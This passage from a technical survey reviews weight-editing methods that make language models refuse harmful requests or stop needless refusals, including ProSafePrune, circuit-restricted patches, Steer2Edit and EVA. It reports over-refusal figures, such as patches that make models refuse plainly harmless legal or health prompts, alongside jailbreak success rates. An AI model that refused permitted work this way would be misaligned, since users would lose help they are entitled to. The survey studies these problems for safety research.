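The result depends heavily on which layers are edited. Editing layers 13 to 16 of Llama-2-7B raised the share of OR-Bench-Hard questions answered from 11% to 73%, but editing the first four layers raised it only to 14% and the last four to 13%. Within the middle layers, editing only the value matrices raised the share to 30.5% and editing only the feed-forward blocks raised it to 19%, while editing only the query matrices brought no improvement. Chen and colleagues chose the layers by how clearly the outputs for the three groups separate, then compared nearby candidates on 50 pseudo-harmful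 and harmful prompts. They edited only one layer in each of the two Qwen2.5 models, because editing more made the models answer some harmful requests.

Like other low-rank edits, this one can change every entry of a matrix, but Chen and colleagues prove an upper limit on how much:

$$\frac{\lVert\Omega W\rVert_F^2}{\lVert W\rVert_F^2} \le \frac{r}{\mathrm{sr}(W)}$$

The left side is the share of the matrix's squared size that lies in the removed directions, and $r$ is the number of those directions. The stable rank $\mathrm{sr}(W)$ measures how evenly the matrix spreads its size over different directions. With 16 directions and an average stable rank of 237 in Llama-2-7B, the limit is about 6.7%. This limit doesn't measure how important the removed directions are. A reduction of at most 6.7% in four layers reversed the model's answer to most borderline questions.

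Using 16 directions also has an advantage over some earlier methods, which remove a single "refusal direction", because refusal directions differ between kinds of prompt. Chen and colleagues computed a refusal direction for each of ten kinds of pseudo-harmful prompt and compared it with the direction for all ten mixed together. The absolute cosine similarities were between 0.55 and 0.73, so removing the mixed direction would remove only 30% to 53% of the squared length of each specific one. *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026) also finds that the over-refusal direction in Llama-3.1-8B differs between tasks. This is a reason to expect any single global direction to miss some needless refusals and remove some justified ones.

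### Fine-tuning against over-refusal

An editor can also fine-tune the weights so that the model stops refusing harmless requests. ACTOR, the method in *Just Enough Shifts* (2025), finds the direction in which the model's internal values differ between refusing and answering. It then fine-tunes the model to shift those values away from refusal for safe prompts and towards it for harmful ones, with a separate target for each prompt. Unlike SafePatching's second difference, this training distinguishes the two kinds of prompt from the start.

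DCR, a 2026 fine-tuning method by Lu and colleagues, was the strongest method that changes weights in a recent comparison. It uses contrastive learning, which trains a model to separate similar examples. *Mitigating LLM Over-Refusal via Dynamic Semantic Routing Calibration* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested it against STL, an older form of safety fine-tuning, and several methods that leave the weights unchanged. DCR scored higher than STL on all five over-refusal tests and all three models. On Llama-3-8B, DCR scored 0.85 on OR-Bench, compared with 0.59 for STL, and 0.93 on XSTest, compared with 0.79. The best possible score on both tests is 1.

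DCR's safety score was slightly lower than STL's on Llama-3-8B (0.91 against 0.93) and Qwen2.5-7B (0.94 against 0.95), but higher on the much smaller Qwen2.5-1.5B (0.81 against 0.72). The comparison has no results for the unedited models, so we can't tell from it whether DCR made any of them less safe. It also leaves out ProSafePrune, whose 71% on OR-Bench-Hard for Llama-3-8B comes from a different set-up.

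Wang and colleagues' own method leaves the weights unchanged. It identifies attention heads (the parallel units within an attention block) that react too strongly to harmless words in alarming sentences, and weakens them only when the model's first token suggests a refusal. On Llama-3-8B it equalled or beat DCR on every over-refusal test, with a safety score of 0.90. In *Please refuse to answer me!*, Qi, Lyu and colleagues (2026) also correct refusals while the model writes, by comparing its token probabilities with and without an extreme safety prompt. They report that refusals of harmless but alarming queries fell by 10.35% on average, while refusals of malicious ones rose by 0.13%.

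Methods that intervene during generation can adapt to each prompt, whereas an edited weight keeps its new value on every prompt. However, the edited model runs faster and needs no extra files or code. Chen and colleagues measured 16 minutes for 200 OR-Bench-Hard questions with ProSafePrune, compared with 20 to 43 minutes for three methods that intervene during generation.

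## Does confining an edit to selected weights keep refusals selective?

SafePatching and ProSafePrune change weights throughout a model or a layer, then use a second difference or a projection to prevent needless refusals. Another approach is to fine-tune the model to refuse harmful requests, using a mask so that training changes only a small, selected set of weights. Every prompt still passes through those weights, so refusals stay selective only if the inputs to those weights are much larger on harmful prompts than on harmless ones.

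### Circuit-restricted weight arithmetic

Kasliwal, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *C-ΔΘ Circuit Restricted Weight Arithmetic for Selective Refusal*, compare matched prompts to find which weights to edit. A circuit is a set of components in a model that together produce a particular behaviour. Their method makes a separate patch for each of five categories: crime, hate, health, legal and sexual content. The prompts come from the CAST dataset, which pairs the harmless instruction "Write three adjectives that describe a day", for example, with the crime variant "Write three words for plotting a heist". The wording is similar, so the model's internal values should differ mainly because of the subject.

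The method measures refusal at the first token of the answer. From more than 100 stock refusals and more than 100 stock openings of compliant answers, Kasliwal and colleagues build two reference distributions over that token, $p_{\text{refuse}}$ and $p_{\text{comply}}$. They compare the model's own distribution $p$ with both:

$$J = \mathrm{KL}(p_{\text{refuse}} \,\|\, p) - \mathrm{KL}(p_{\text{comply}} \,\|\, p)$$

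KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, so a large $J$ means the model is far from refusing. The paper states the opposite, but this shouldn't affect the selection, because the scores drop the sign.

A variant of integrated gradients called EAP-IG then scores each component. It takes the difference between the component's values on the harmful prompt and the matched harmless one, and multiplies this by the average gradient of $J$ at three points on the path between them. If the value rises from 0.2 to 1.0 and the average gradient is 0.5, the score for that pair is 0.4. A component with the same value on both prompts scores zero, even if the model needs it to understand English. The component's final score is the average absolute value of its scores over all the prompt pairs.

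The candidates are the outputs of the down matrices, the last matrix in each feed-forward block, in every layer except the first. The mask usually contains the top 15%. The main text applies this cut-off within each layer and the appendix applies it across the whole model, which could give quite different masks. The down matrices hold about 23% of the weights in Llama-3.1-8B, so a 15% mask covers about 3.4% of the model.

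In the second stage, Kasliwal and colleagues fine-tune two copies of the model on the harmful prompts. One copy learns to begin with a stock refusal and the other with a stock compliant opening. In both, training may change only the weights in the mask. The patch is the difference between the copies, multiplied by a strength $\alpha$:

$$\theta' = \theta_0 + \alpha\,(\theta^{+} - \theta^{-})$$

Here $\theta_0$ is the original model, $\theta^{+}$ the refusing copy and $\theta^{-}$ the complying one. Suppose a weight starts at 0.400 and ends at 0.404 in the refusing copy and 0.398 in the complying one. The difference is 0.006, and a strength of 3.6, the highest in the study, moves the weight to about 0.422, more than five times as far from its starting value as training moved it in the refusing copy. If training had moved the weight by the same amount in both copies, for instance because both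 learned to write short stock phrases, the difference would be zero.

The harmless prompts affect only the choice of weights. Neither fine-tuning run penalises the model for refusing a harmless request, so the training doesn't teach it when to answer.

### Thirty tests against unrestricted edits

Kasliwal and colleagues tested the method on six Llama and Gemma models with 1 to 12 billion weights. They used five categories for each model, making 30 settings. Each setting has 500 harmful test prompts, and all 30 settings share the same 500 harmless instructions.

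The most useful comparison is with contrastive weight steering, a 2025 method that also trains a refusing copy and a complying copy and adds their difference, but without a mask. Two other baselines leave the weights alone. Activation steering adds a fixed vector to the model's internal values while it generates, and conditional steering adds the vector only when a test of the prompt suggests that it is harmful. Averaging the published results over all 30 settings gives:

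| Method | Harmful prompts refused | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 23.2% | 0.9% |
| Activation steering | 72.7% | 43.4% |
| Conditional steering | 59.6% | 10.3% |
| Weight steering, no mask | 63.6% | 14.0% |
| Circuit-restricted edit | 62.3% | 4.2% |

The two weight edits refused about the same number of harmful prompts, but the restricted edit refused less than a third as many harmless ones. Its rate of needless refusals was lower in all 30 settings. The gap was largest for crime requests on Llama-3.2-3B, where weight steering refused 80.8% of harmful prompts and 37.4% of harmless ones (187 prompts), while the restricted edit refused 80.4% and 1.8% (9 prompts).

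The refusal rates are similar partly because Kasliwal and colleagues adjusted the strength of weight steering to match their own method. For health requests on Llama-3.2-3B, however, the model refused 64.0% of harmful prompts after weight steering and 34.4% after the restricted edit. Part of the difference in needless refusals there (28.8% against 3.4%) therefore comes from weight steering being the stronger edit.

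The methods also differed in more than the mask. Weight steering used LoRA (low-rank updates) on all the attention and feed-forward matrices, with a learning rate of 0.0001 for four epochs. The restricted edit trained the masked weights directly, at a rate three to ten times lower, for eight epochs. Any of these choices could affect how far refusals spread to harmless prompts. Showing that the choice of weights matters requires keeping the training fixed and changing only the mask, as Kasliwal and colleagues did in a separate control that edited the lowest-ranked components.

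The paper uses a single random seed for each setting. Random variation could hardly make the restricted edit better in all 30 settings, so the direction of the result is fairly secure, but the exact figures for any one model and category are less certain. The strengths also vary between 1.5 and 3.6 across models and categories, and the paper doesn't state which prompts were used to choose them.

#### How hard were the harmless prompts?

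The harmless set consists of plain instructions like the one about describing a day, and the unedited models refused at most 1.4% of them. None of the tests used borderline questions such as "How can I kill a Python process?". This matters because the row deletions by Eswar and colleagues also looked selective on CAST's harmless prompts, yet made Llama-3.1-8B refuse most of the borderline questions in OR-Bench-Hard. The 1.8% on Llama-3.2-3B therefore shows that the crime patch doesn't make the model refuse everything, but it is little evidence of how the patched model handles requests that merely sound criminal. Kasliwal and colleagues list refusals of borderline prompts as a possible side effect.

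The refusal count may also overstate how well the edit works. Each answer was cut off at 50 tokens and counted as a refusal if either of two classifiers labelled it one. The patch trains the model to start with a stock refusal, so an answer that starts this way and complies later would still count as a refusal. None of the harmful prompts were jailbreaks.

#### What the edits did to utility

In 28 of the 30 settings, MMLU scores fell by at most 1.6 points. The exceptions were both on Llama-3.2-3B, where the crime patch (strength 3.6) lowered the score from 61.7% to 55.7% and the hate patch (strength 2.5) lowered it to 59.5%. The other three patches on this model had strengths of 2.0 or less and lowered the score by 1.2 to 1.6 points. This suggests that the crime patch's large loss came from amplifying the difference too much, though five patches on one model are limited evidence. Llama-3.1-8B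 lost at most 1.4 points at strengths of up to 3.0.

GSM8K accuracy fell by at most 3.0 points in any setting. On Llama-3.1-8B, the crime patch lowered it from 83.0% to 80.6%, whereas it fell by about 32 points when Eswar and colleagues deleted rows for the same category. The two groups measured accuracy differently, but training a few per cent of the weights clearly did much less harm than deleting 2% of the rows.

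### Weak results for health and legal requests

After the restricted edit, the models refused an average of 83.5% of crime requests and 82.6% of hate requests, but only 49.4% of health requests and 33.1% of legal ones. Refusal rates ranged from 34.4% to 76.0% for health and from 24.4% to 52.6% for legal. Most of these rates are still large increases over the unedited models, which refused 12.0% of health requests and 3.3% of legal ones.

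Kasliwal and colleagues think the edit works best where the original model already refuses fairly often, because there is then a clearer mechanism to find. The results for sexual content don't fit this explanation well. The unedited models refused only 1.6% to 13.6% of requests for sexual content, while the patched models refused 48.4% to 93.8%. Gemma-3-4B went from 8.0% to 93.8%, the highest refusal rate in all 30 results.

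The prompts offer another explanation. One "harmful" legal prompt in CAST is "Write three terms defining a court verdict", and one health prompt asks for three words on feeling unwell. Most people would call both harmless. They count as harmful only under a policy that forbids a model from discussing law or medicine, and ordinary safety training gives a model no reason to refuse them. A model can therefore succeed in these categories through refusals that XSTest or OR-Bench would count as needless. The medical and legal prompts on which row deletion worked so badly came from the same dataset, so their labels may partly explain that result too.

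### Does a crime patch affect only crime?

A selective patch should also leave refusal rates in other categories unchanged. Kasliwal and colleagues tested each patched model on SORRY-Bench, whose prompts differ in style from CAST's. The table shows the refusal rates for Gemma-3-4B. The numbers of prompts can be inferred from the published percentages.

| SORRY-Bench requests | Prompts | Unedited | Crime patch | Hate patch | Health patch | Legal patch | Sexual patch |
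|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crime | 180 | 75.6% | 90.6% | 69.4% | 76.1% | 86.1% | 78.9% |
| Hate | 80 | 73.8% | 88.8% | 75.0% | 81.3% | 87.5% | 82.5% |
| Health | 10 | 0% | 80% | 50% | 80% | 80% | 90% |
| Legal | 20 | 20% | 80% | 70% | 90% | 90% | 95% |
| Sexual | 40 | 70.0% | 95.0% | 65.0% | 80.0% | 90.0% | 85.0% |
| All | 440 | 62.7% | 86.4% | 66.4% | 76.8% | 83.6% | 78.2% |

The crime patch raised refusals of legal requests from 20% to 80% (from 4 prompts to 16). Kasliwal and colleagues call this useful transfer and take it as a sign that the edit captures a general representation of safety. That is a fair reading for a developer who wants fewer unsafe answers of every kind, because SORRY-Bench treats all of its prompts as requests to refuse.

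It is spillover for a developer who wanted to patch one category. A company that offers legal information might want its model to refuse to plan a burglary but still explain the penalty for one. On this model, the patches' effects hardly match their categories. Only the crime patch works best on its own category. The hate patch has the least effect on hate requests of all five, and the sexual-content patch raises refusals of legal requests slightly more than the legal patch does. With only 20 legal and 10 health prompts, small differences in those rows mean little, but the change from 4 refusals to 16 is too large to dismiss.

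It is harder to tell whether the spillover reaches harmless requests. With the crime patch, this model refused only 1.2% of CAST's harmless instructions, but those are mostly about everyday subjects. Kasliwal and colleagues could have tested the crime patch on the 500 legal prompts they had from CAST, but they report each patch only on its own category. A set of ordinary questions about criminal law would be an even better test.

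All five patches made Gemma-3-12B less safe on SORRY-Bench, lowering its refusal rate from 62.3% to between 38.0% and 52.5%. The crime patch raised refusals of CAST's crime prompts from 32.8% to 93.4% but lowered refusals of SORRY-Bench's crime prompts from 77.2% to 56.1%. The sexual-content patch lowered refusals in its own SORRY-Bench category from 29 of 40 prompts to 11. These figures appear only in the appendix, without an explanation, while the main text reports improvements on two smaller models. On the other five models, 24 of the 25 patches raised the overall refusal rate and the remaining one left it almost unchanged. On Gemma, the edit may have tied refusal to CAST's short, formulaic instructions and disturbed the model's existing refusals of more natural ones. Whatever the cause, someone patching a model can't rely on a gain measured with the dataset that produced the patch.

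### Training the top 1% of weights by ESI

Qi and colleagues use their ESI score in a selective training method called Safety Enhancement Tuning, which is simpler because it needs no complying copy and no amplification. The table compares it with other ways of training the base version of Llama-3-8B on the same data. The last two columns give attack success rates.

| Weights trained | HarmBench | WildJailbreak |
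|---|---|---|
| None | 41.2% | 62.5% |
| Random 1% | 32.7% | 55.1% |
| LoRA | 18.4% | 38.6% |
| 1% chosen as safety neurons | 17.0% | 36.9% |
| SafeLoRA | 13.6% | 30.9% |
| 1% with the highest ESI | 5.2% | 14.3% |
| All weights | 4.0% | 12.9% |

SafeLoRA limits the low-rank update to directions in which the official chat version of a model differs from its base version. It therefore requires an existing aligned model.

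The HarmBench figures are higher in the paper's text than in its table, but the ESI weights outperform random ones by more than 25 points on either set of figures. For Qwen2.5-14B, the text gives 10.1% and the table gives 4.1%. The 10.1% may be the WildJailbreak result, which is the same number, copied by mistake.

The comparison with random weights is the fairest, because both runs trained the same number of weights with the same settings. The comparison with LoRA is harder to interpret. LoRA used a higher learning rate and a different kind of update, and it did much worse than training all the weights, even though that involved no selection. Its weak result after 100 steps may reflect slow learning rather than a poor choice of weights. Training the ESI weights also worked well on a second dataset, in which the refusals include written reasoning. Attack success on HarmBench fell to 7.4%,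 compared with 22.1% for SafeLoRA.

Qi and colleagues did not measure over-refusal, so a model that refused every prompt containing the word "kill" could have looked just as good in their tests. Neither the training data nor the ESI score includes harmless prompts, so nothing in the procedure favours weights that stay inactive on them. Weight steering on Llama-3.2-3B also used only harmful prompts for training, and the resulting model refused more than a third of plainly harmless instructions while looking highly successful on the harmful ones. Running XSTest before and after Safety Enhancement Tuning would show whether it has the same problem.

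### Edits computed from a steering vector

Some methods calculate the new weights directly, without fine-tuning. *Steer2Edit* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026) starts with a steering vector $v$, the average difference in a block's output between answers that refuse and answers that don't. It uses this vector to determine which attention heads and feed-forward neurons to change, and by how much, whereas activation steering would add the vector to the model's internal values on every prompt.

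For each component with weights $W$, the edit is a matrix of rank one, meaning a single column multiplied by a single row:

$$\Delta W = \lambda\,\hat{v}\,\hat{k}^{\top}, \qquad \hat{k} = \frac{W^{\top}v}{\lVert W^{\top}v\rVert_2}$$

The vector $\hat{v}$ is $v$ scaled to length one, and $\lambda$ sets the size of the edit. Substituting $\hat{k}$ gives an equivalent form that is easier to interpret:

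$$W' = (I + c\,\hat{v}\hat{v}^{\top})\,W, \qquad c = \frac{\lambda}{\lVert W^{\top}\hat{v}\rVert_2}$$

The edit multiplies the component's existing contribution towards refusal by $1 + c$ and leaves the rest of its output unchanged. Suppose a head contributes 2 in the direction of refusal on a harmful prompt and 0.1 on a harmless one. With $c = 0.5$, these become 3 and 0.15. Activation steering would add the same amount to both. The edit is therefore selective to the extent that the head already distinguishes the two prompts, and it also strengthens any needless refusals the head contributes to.

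A soft threshold decides which components change:

$$\lambda = \mathrm{sign}(g)\,\frac{\max(|g| - \rho\alpha,\ 0)}{\rho(1-\alpha)}$$

The score $g$ is the cosine similarity between $v$ and the component's output for an average input, and $\rho$ and $\alpha$ set the overall size and sparsity of the edit. (This $\alpha$ is unrelated to the strength of the circuit-restricted edit.) With $\rho = 0.4$ and $\alpha = 0.5$, the threshold is 0.2. A component with a score of 0.3 gets $\lambda = 0.5$, one with a score of −0.25 gets $\lambda = -0.25$, and one with a score of 0.1 doesn't change. A component just above the threshold changes only a little, so there is no jump at the cut-off as there is with a top-1% rule.

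#### What Steer2Edit gains and costs

Sun and colleagues tested Llama-2-7B-Chat on AdvBench requests with adversarial endings, some found by gradient-based search and others written by a language model trained for the task. The edit raised the average refusal rate from 49.9% to 88.2%, but average accuracy on tests of mathematics, programming and common sense fell by about a fifth, from 35.5% to 28.0%. Accuracy fell partly because they chose the settings by refusal rate alone, though on separate validation data.

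Steer2Edit also measured over-refusal on OR-Bench-Hard, making it one of the few tests of a restricted edit on borderline questions. The edit raised the refusal rate on these questions from 60.1% to about 66%, a small increase compared with the gain in safety. At a similar over-refusal rate, the model refused only 60.5% of attacks with activation steering, about 28 percentage points fewer than with Steer2Edit.

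One variant of the edit helps to explain where its selectivity comes from. Sun and colleagues replaced $\hat{k}$ with the direction of the average input, which made the edit active on nearly every prompt. Refusals of attacks hardly changed, at 87.9%, but average accuracy fell to 21.8%. On Mistral-7B, the same change raised refusals from 73.2% to 77.5% and lowered accuracy from 40.2% to 34.0%. The original edit and the variant used the same scores to choose components, so the difference comes from which inputs activate the edit.

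The other variant removed the part of the formula that sets weak components to zero, so every component changed. Llama-2 then refused almost no attacks and answered only 6.3% of the test questions correctly, while Mistral scored zero on both. This is strong evidence against using this formula to edit every component. It doesn't prove that the number of edited components caused the failure, because changing every component may also have made the total edit much larger.

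The edits that raised refusals were mostly in late-layer attention heads, and changing feed-forward neurons alone had a much weaker effect. Kasliwal and colleagues, however, edited only feed-forward weights and still raised refusals substantially. So a successful edit in one place doesn't mean refusals depend only on that place.

### Selecting rows with a probe, or a whole layer

Wang, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Model Surgery*, also avoid fine-tuning the model. They train a small linear classifier, called a behaviour probe, to recognise toxic behaviour from the model's internal values. They use the probe to select rows in the weight matrices, then shift those rows along the probe's direction. This takes no more compute than running the model. Toxicity fell by up to 90.0% on RealToxicityPrompts, a set of sentence openings that tend to lead to toxic text, and by 49.2% on ToxiGen. The probe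 plays much the same role as Steer2Edit's vector, since both methods use a direction inside the model to choose which weights to change. But a model can produce less toxic text without refusing anything, so these results don't show how the edited model treats harmless questions about dangerous subjects.

An earlier method, DINM (2024), compared the model's internal values for a safe and an unsafe answer to the same prompt, selected the layer where they differed most, and trained that layer's down matrix to favour the safe answer. In Llama-2-7B, one such matrix has about 45 million weights, or 0.7% of the model. That is a smaller share than the circuit-restricted mask uses, but DINM can change any row in the matrix, whether it helps to produce refusals or stores unrelated facts.

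Editing a single layer may also be too little to increase refusals. Sun and colleagues adapted AlphaEdit, a method for changing individual facts, to encourage refusals by editing one down matrix of Llama-2-7B-Chat. The refusal rate under attack rose only from 49.9% to 50.3%. AlphaEdit also forbids changes that would affect ordinary prompts, and Sun and colleagues think this constraint was too strict, so the small gain can't be attributed to editing one layer alone.

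### A patch that leaves the weights unchanged

The learned prefix of Arif and colleagues changes no existing weights. They train its 50 vectors in two stages, using answers from a safer reference model. First the patched model learns to imitate those answers. Then it learns, through direct preference optimisation, to prefer them to the original model's answers. For the second stage they keep only pairs in which the preferred answer is both clearly safer than the other and safe in itself, since a less harmful answer can still be harmful.

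On Llama-2-7B, the prefix lowered the toxicity score from 0.78 to 0.24, and a LoRA update with 200 times as many parameters lowered it to 0.21. The prefix took 1.7 hours to train and slowed the model by 2.5%. LoRA took 2.3 hours and slowed the model by 24%, although a developer can avoid this slowdown by permanently adding the update to the weights. In a separate test with 320 HarmBench requests, models with a prefix had attack success rates close to those of the safer reference models.

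A prefix is easy to remove and can't damage the stored weights. But every token of every prompt can attend to the prefix's 50 vectors, so it can influence harmless requests as easily as harmful ones. Although the prefix has only about 200,000 parameters, far fewer than a mask covering 1% of a 7-billion-weight model, its size doesn't limit how many prompts it affects. Arif and colleagues' main tests measure toxicity, bias, attack success and fluency, but not whether the patched models refuse harmless questions.

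## How can other abilities be protected when they use the same weights?

When a weight affects both safety and other tasks, choosing which weights to change can't separate the two. Developers can still choose how far to move that weight and how to combine its change with changes to other weights. Each row of a weight matrix acts on thousands of inputs, so some combinations of changes alter the output a lot on harmful prompts and very little on ordinary ones.

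### Making important weights harder to move

Elastic weight consolidation, which DeepMind researchers introduced in 2017 for training a network on one task after another, adds a penalty to the training loss:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathcal{L}_{\text{safety}}(\theta) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i F_i\,(\theta_i - \theta_{0,i})^2$$

Here $\theta_{0,i}$ is the original value of weight $i$ and $F_i$ is its Fisher information on ordinary data, so the penalty estimates how far the edit shifts the model's answers on that data.

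Suppose $\lambda = 1$ and the safety loss falls by 0.2 for each unit that either of two weights moves. If one weight has $F = 4$ and the other has $F = 0.4$, the first moves by 0.05 and the second by 0.5. Set difference would have frozen the first weight, whereas the penalty lets it contribute a little.

The penalty treats each weight separately, so it estimates interference only roughly. Suppose two weights in the same row of a weight matrix read inputs that are always equal on ordinary text. Raising one weight by 0.1 and lowering the other by 0.1 leaves the output on that text unchanged, while raising both changes it. If the two weights have the same Fisher information, both edits get the same penalty. Distinguishing the edits would require storing a value for every pair of weights, which is far too many for a whole model.

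Even the simple version needs the importance and original value of every weight that training may change. In *DNAlign*, Dang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) consider this too resource-intensive for models with billions of weights. The objection is weaker for a masked patch, because an editor who trains 1% of the weights needs these values only for that 1%.

An editor can also scale down whole parts of a finished patch. Wu and colleagues' method, ENCHTABLE, scales a safety difference at a coarse and a fine level before adding it to a fine-tuned model. On medical models, which plain addition had made less safe, ENCHTABLE had an unsafe rate of 0.002 and a utility score of 0.738, compared with 0.048 and 0.569 for the best earlier method. However, ENCHTABLE also trains the safety difference in an unusual way, so these figures don't isolate the effect of scaling.

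### Protecting stored inputs

Closed-form editing calculates new weights with a formula instead of training them. It developed as a way to correct facts, and it treats the down matrix of a feed-forward block as a memory that returns a certain output for each input. ROME, from 2022, writes one fact exactly while changing the outputs for a stored set of other inputs as little as possible. MEMIT, from 2023, relaxes the exact requirement so that it can write thousands of facts together. Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaEdit*, give its basic objective as

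$$\min_{\Delta}\ \lVert (W+\Delta)K_1 - V_1\rVert^2 + \lVert (W+\Delta)K_0 - V_0\rVert^2$$

The columns of $K_1$ are the inputs to edit and those of $V_1$ the outputs that the editor wants for them. The columns of $K_0$ are the inputs to protect, usually taken from 100,000 Wikipedia facts, and $V_0 = WK_0$ holds their present outputs. The second term therefore equals $\lVert\Delta K_0\rVert^2$, the total squared change in the protected outputs. Setting the derivative to zero gives

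$$\Delta = R K_1^{\top}\left(K_0K_0^{\top} + K_1K_1^{\top}\right)^{-1}, \qquad R = V_1 - WK_1$$

The matrix $K_0K_0^{\top}$ measures how strongly the protected inputs use each direction, and its inverse shrinks the edit in the directions they use most. Unlike the Fisher penalty, the matrix also measures which input components occur together, so it shows whether the effects of two weight changes cancel or add up.

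The result is still a compromise between making the intended change and preserving the protected outputs. Suppose an editor wants to raise one output by 10 for the input $(0.8, 0.6)$, and the protected inputs are $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$. The formula gives the edit $(4, 3)$, which raises the output by only 5 and also changes the two protected outputs by 4 and 3. Giving more weight to the protected inputs would reduce both the unwanted changes and the intended one.

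### Projecting the edit onto the null space

AlphaEdit replaces this compromise by allowing only edits in directions that the protected inputs don't use at all. Together, these directions form the null space of those inputs.

To find these directions, Fang and colleagues calculate the eigenvectors of $K_0K_0^{\top}$ and keep those whose eigenvalue is zero. For each such eigenvector $u$,

$$\lVert K_0^{\top}u\rVert^2 = u^{\top}K_0K_0^{\top}u = 0$$

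so every protected input has a component of zero along $u$. If these eigenvectors are the columns of $\hat{U}$, the projection $P = \hat{U}\hat{U}^{\top}$ satisfies $PK_0 = 0$. Adding the projected edit then leaves the protected outputs unchanged:

$$(W + \Delta P)K_0 = WK_0 + \Delta(PK_0) = WK_0$$

If the only protected input is $(1, 0)$, the projection sets the first value of an edit to 0. An edit of $(3, 4)$ becomes $(0, 4)$, and its effect on the protected input falls from 3 to 0. On the harmful input $(0.8, 0.6)$, the original edit changes the output by $0.8 \times 3 + 0.6 \times 4 = 4.8$, while the projected edit changes it by $0.6 \times 4 = 2.4$, half as much.

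The editor could restore the full effect by doubling the projected edit to $(0, 8)$. This would still leave the output for $(1, 0)$ unchanged, but the output for an unprotected input such as $(0, 1)$ would change by 8 instead of 4. AlphaEdit makes a similar adjustment by solving for the best edit within the free directions, with a penalty on its size. Projection lets an editor change shared weights, but no adjustment would help if the harmful input were $(1, 0)$ itself, because projection keeps the output for that input fixed.

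#### Why the cut-off returns

Real inputs leave few directions completely free. The down matrices of Llama-3-8B read 14,336 values, and 100,000 stored inputs will normally use every direction at least slightly. Few eigenvalues are then exactly zero, so Fang and colleagues treat any up to $10^{-2}$ as zero. For a cut-off of $\tau$, the change in the protected outputs has the limit

$$\lVert \Delta P K_0\rVert^2 \le \tau\,\lVert \Delta P\rVert^2$$

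A higher cut-off lets the edit use more directions but allows more damage to other abilities. The right value also depends on how large the inputs are and on whether the editor sums or averages over them, so a value chosen for one model may not suit another.

#### What the protection covers

The protection covers any combination of the stored inputs, but not prompts whose inputs have components in other directions. Inputs taken from Wikipedia facts, for example, may leave requests to an assistant unprotected, because the facts include few of them. An editor who wants the model to keep explaining how to kill a Python process should store inputs from such questions, though this also protects the model's response to any directions they share with requests to kill a person.

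The guarantee also covers only the output of one matrix. Later layers receive unchanged inputs only if nothing has changed at the other tokens they read, and those tokens may not be in the stored set. Even the small errors that the cut-off allows can make the next edited layer's inputs differ from those stored for it.

After 2,000 edits to Llama-3-8B on CounterFact, a set of deliberately false facts, AlphaEdit had succeeded with 98.9% of the edits and MEMIT with 65.7%. Accuracy on related facts that should have stayed the same fell from 89.5% to 67.9% with AlphaEdit and to 51.6% with MEMIT. AlphaEdit's projection prevented much of the damage to other knowledge, but far from all of it.

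Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, obtained nearly the same results on Llama-3-8B, although the protection weakened after several thousand successive edits. On Gemma-2-2B, only 45% of the edits succeeded. They suspect that this model's extra normalisation step rescales the edited matrix's output, which the formula doesn't account for. They also found that edited models wrote incoherent text, but couldn't determine whether the edits or a fault in the published code caused this. The success rates compare the probabilities of two answers, so they could stay high even when a model wrote incoherent text.

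### EVA: direct edits against jailbreaks

A group that adapted AlphaEdit to encourage refusals had almost no success on Llama-2-7B-Chat, possibly because AlphaEdit's projection was too strict. *EVA* (Wang, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) uses MEMIT's softer preservation term instead and reports large reductions in attack success.

EVA first has GPT-4o pick out the word that carries the harmful intent, such as "hack". EVA then runs the model on several harmful sentences containing that word and averages the down matrix's inputs at the word's position. This average, $k^*$, is the input to edit. Next, EVA searches for an output $v^*$ that makes the model answer "I'm sorry, I can't assist with that", with a penalty for changing the model's answers to harmless queries. The closed-form solution changes the down matrix so that it maps $k^*$ to approximately $v^*$, with a preservation term calculated from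 Wikipedia. EVA spreads the change over several layers to avoid a large edit in any one.

The table averages attack success over three jailbreak methods and four sets of harmful requests. For the adaptive attacks, Wang and colleagues generated new jailbreak prompts against the edited model.

| Model | Attack success before | After EVA | After EVA, adaptive attacks | MT-Bench before → after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
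| Vicuna-7B | 82.1% | 6.8% | 11.2% | 6.77 → 6.84 |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 23.2% | 0.1% | 0.0% | 6.89 → 6.31 |
| Mistral-7B | 86.3% | 8.9% | 12.2% | 7.93 → 7.35 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 31.4% | 0.3% | 0.5% | 7.79 → 7.44 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 63.4% | 1.2% | 11.3% | 8.82 → 8.48 |

The edits are clearly effective against these attacks, including the adaptive ones, but they lowered the conversation score by 0.34 to 0.58 points on four of the five models. On Vicuna, EVA was only slightly safer than Circuit Breakers, a defence that trains the model's internal representations (6.7% against 7.3% in the paper's efficiency comparison). However, Circuit Breakers lowered Vicuna's MT-Bench score to 5.25 and took 1.0 hours to apply, compared with 0.4 hours for EVA.

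The evidence on arithmetic is unreliable. Wang and colleagues list GSM8K accuracies of 94% to 99% for all five unedited models, including Llama-2-7B-Chat, which solved 23% of these problems in the ProSafePrune tests. These figures must measure something other than ordinary accuracy, so their stability after editing doesn't show that the models kept their mathematical ability.

The main results also include no test of over-refusal. Such a test is especially important for EVA because it links refusal to the model's internal response to words such as "hack" or "kill", which also appear in harmless questions. Attention has already mixed in some context by the layers that EVA edits, so the model may still distinguish killing a process from killing a person. The Wikipedia inputs cover harmless uses of such words in articles, but few in questions to an assistant.

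Choosing the wrong words damages utility. When Llama-2-7B-Chat selected the harmful words itself, its choices matched GPT-4o's 54.5% of the time. The edited model then scored 5.39 on MT-Bench instead of 6.31, and attacks succeeded more often.

The fixed refusal sentence also made the edits more effective against one gradient-based attack on Llama-3.1-8B. The attack's success rate fell from 54.5% to 0.75% with the fixed sentence, but only to 21.25% when each edit aimed at a refusal written for the particular request. The MT-Bench scores were nearly equal. Wang and colleagues think that a small edit has too little capacity to produce many different refusals. The drawback of the fixed sentence is that the model gives no reason for refusing.

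#### Editing image inputs

Models that read images and text represent an image as a sequence of tokens. For these models, EVA also edits the response to the image token that receives the most attention from the harmful word. The next table gives attack success on MM-SafetyBench prompts that combine a harmful picture with harmful text inside the image. MM-Vet-v2 tests general ability with images.

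| Model | Attack success before | Text edit only | Text and image edit | MM-Vet-v2 before → after both edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 37% | 33% | 13% | 28.5 → 28.3 |
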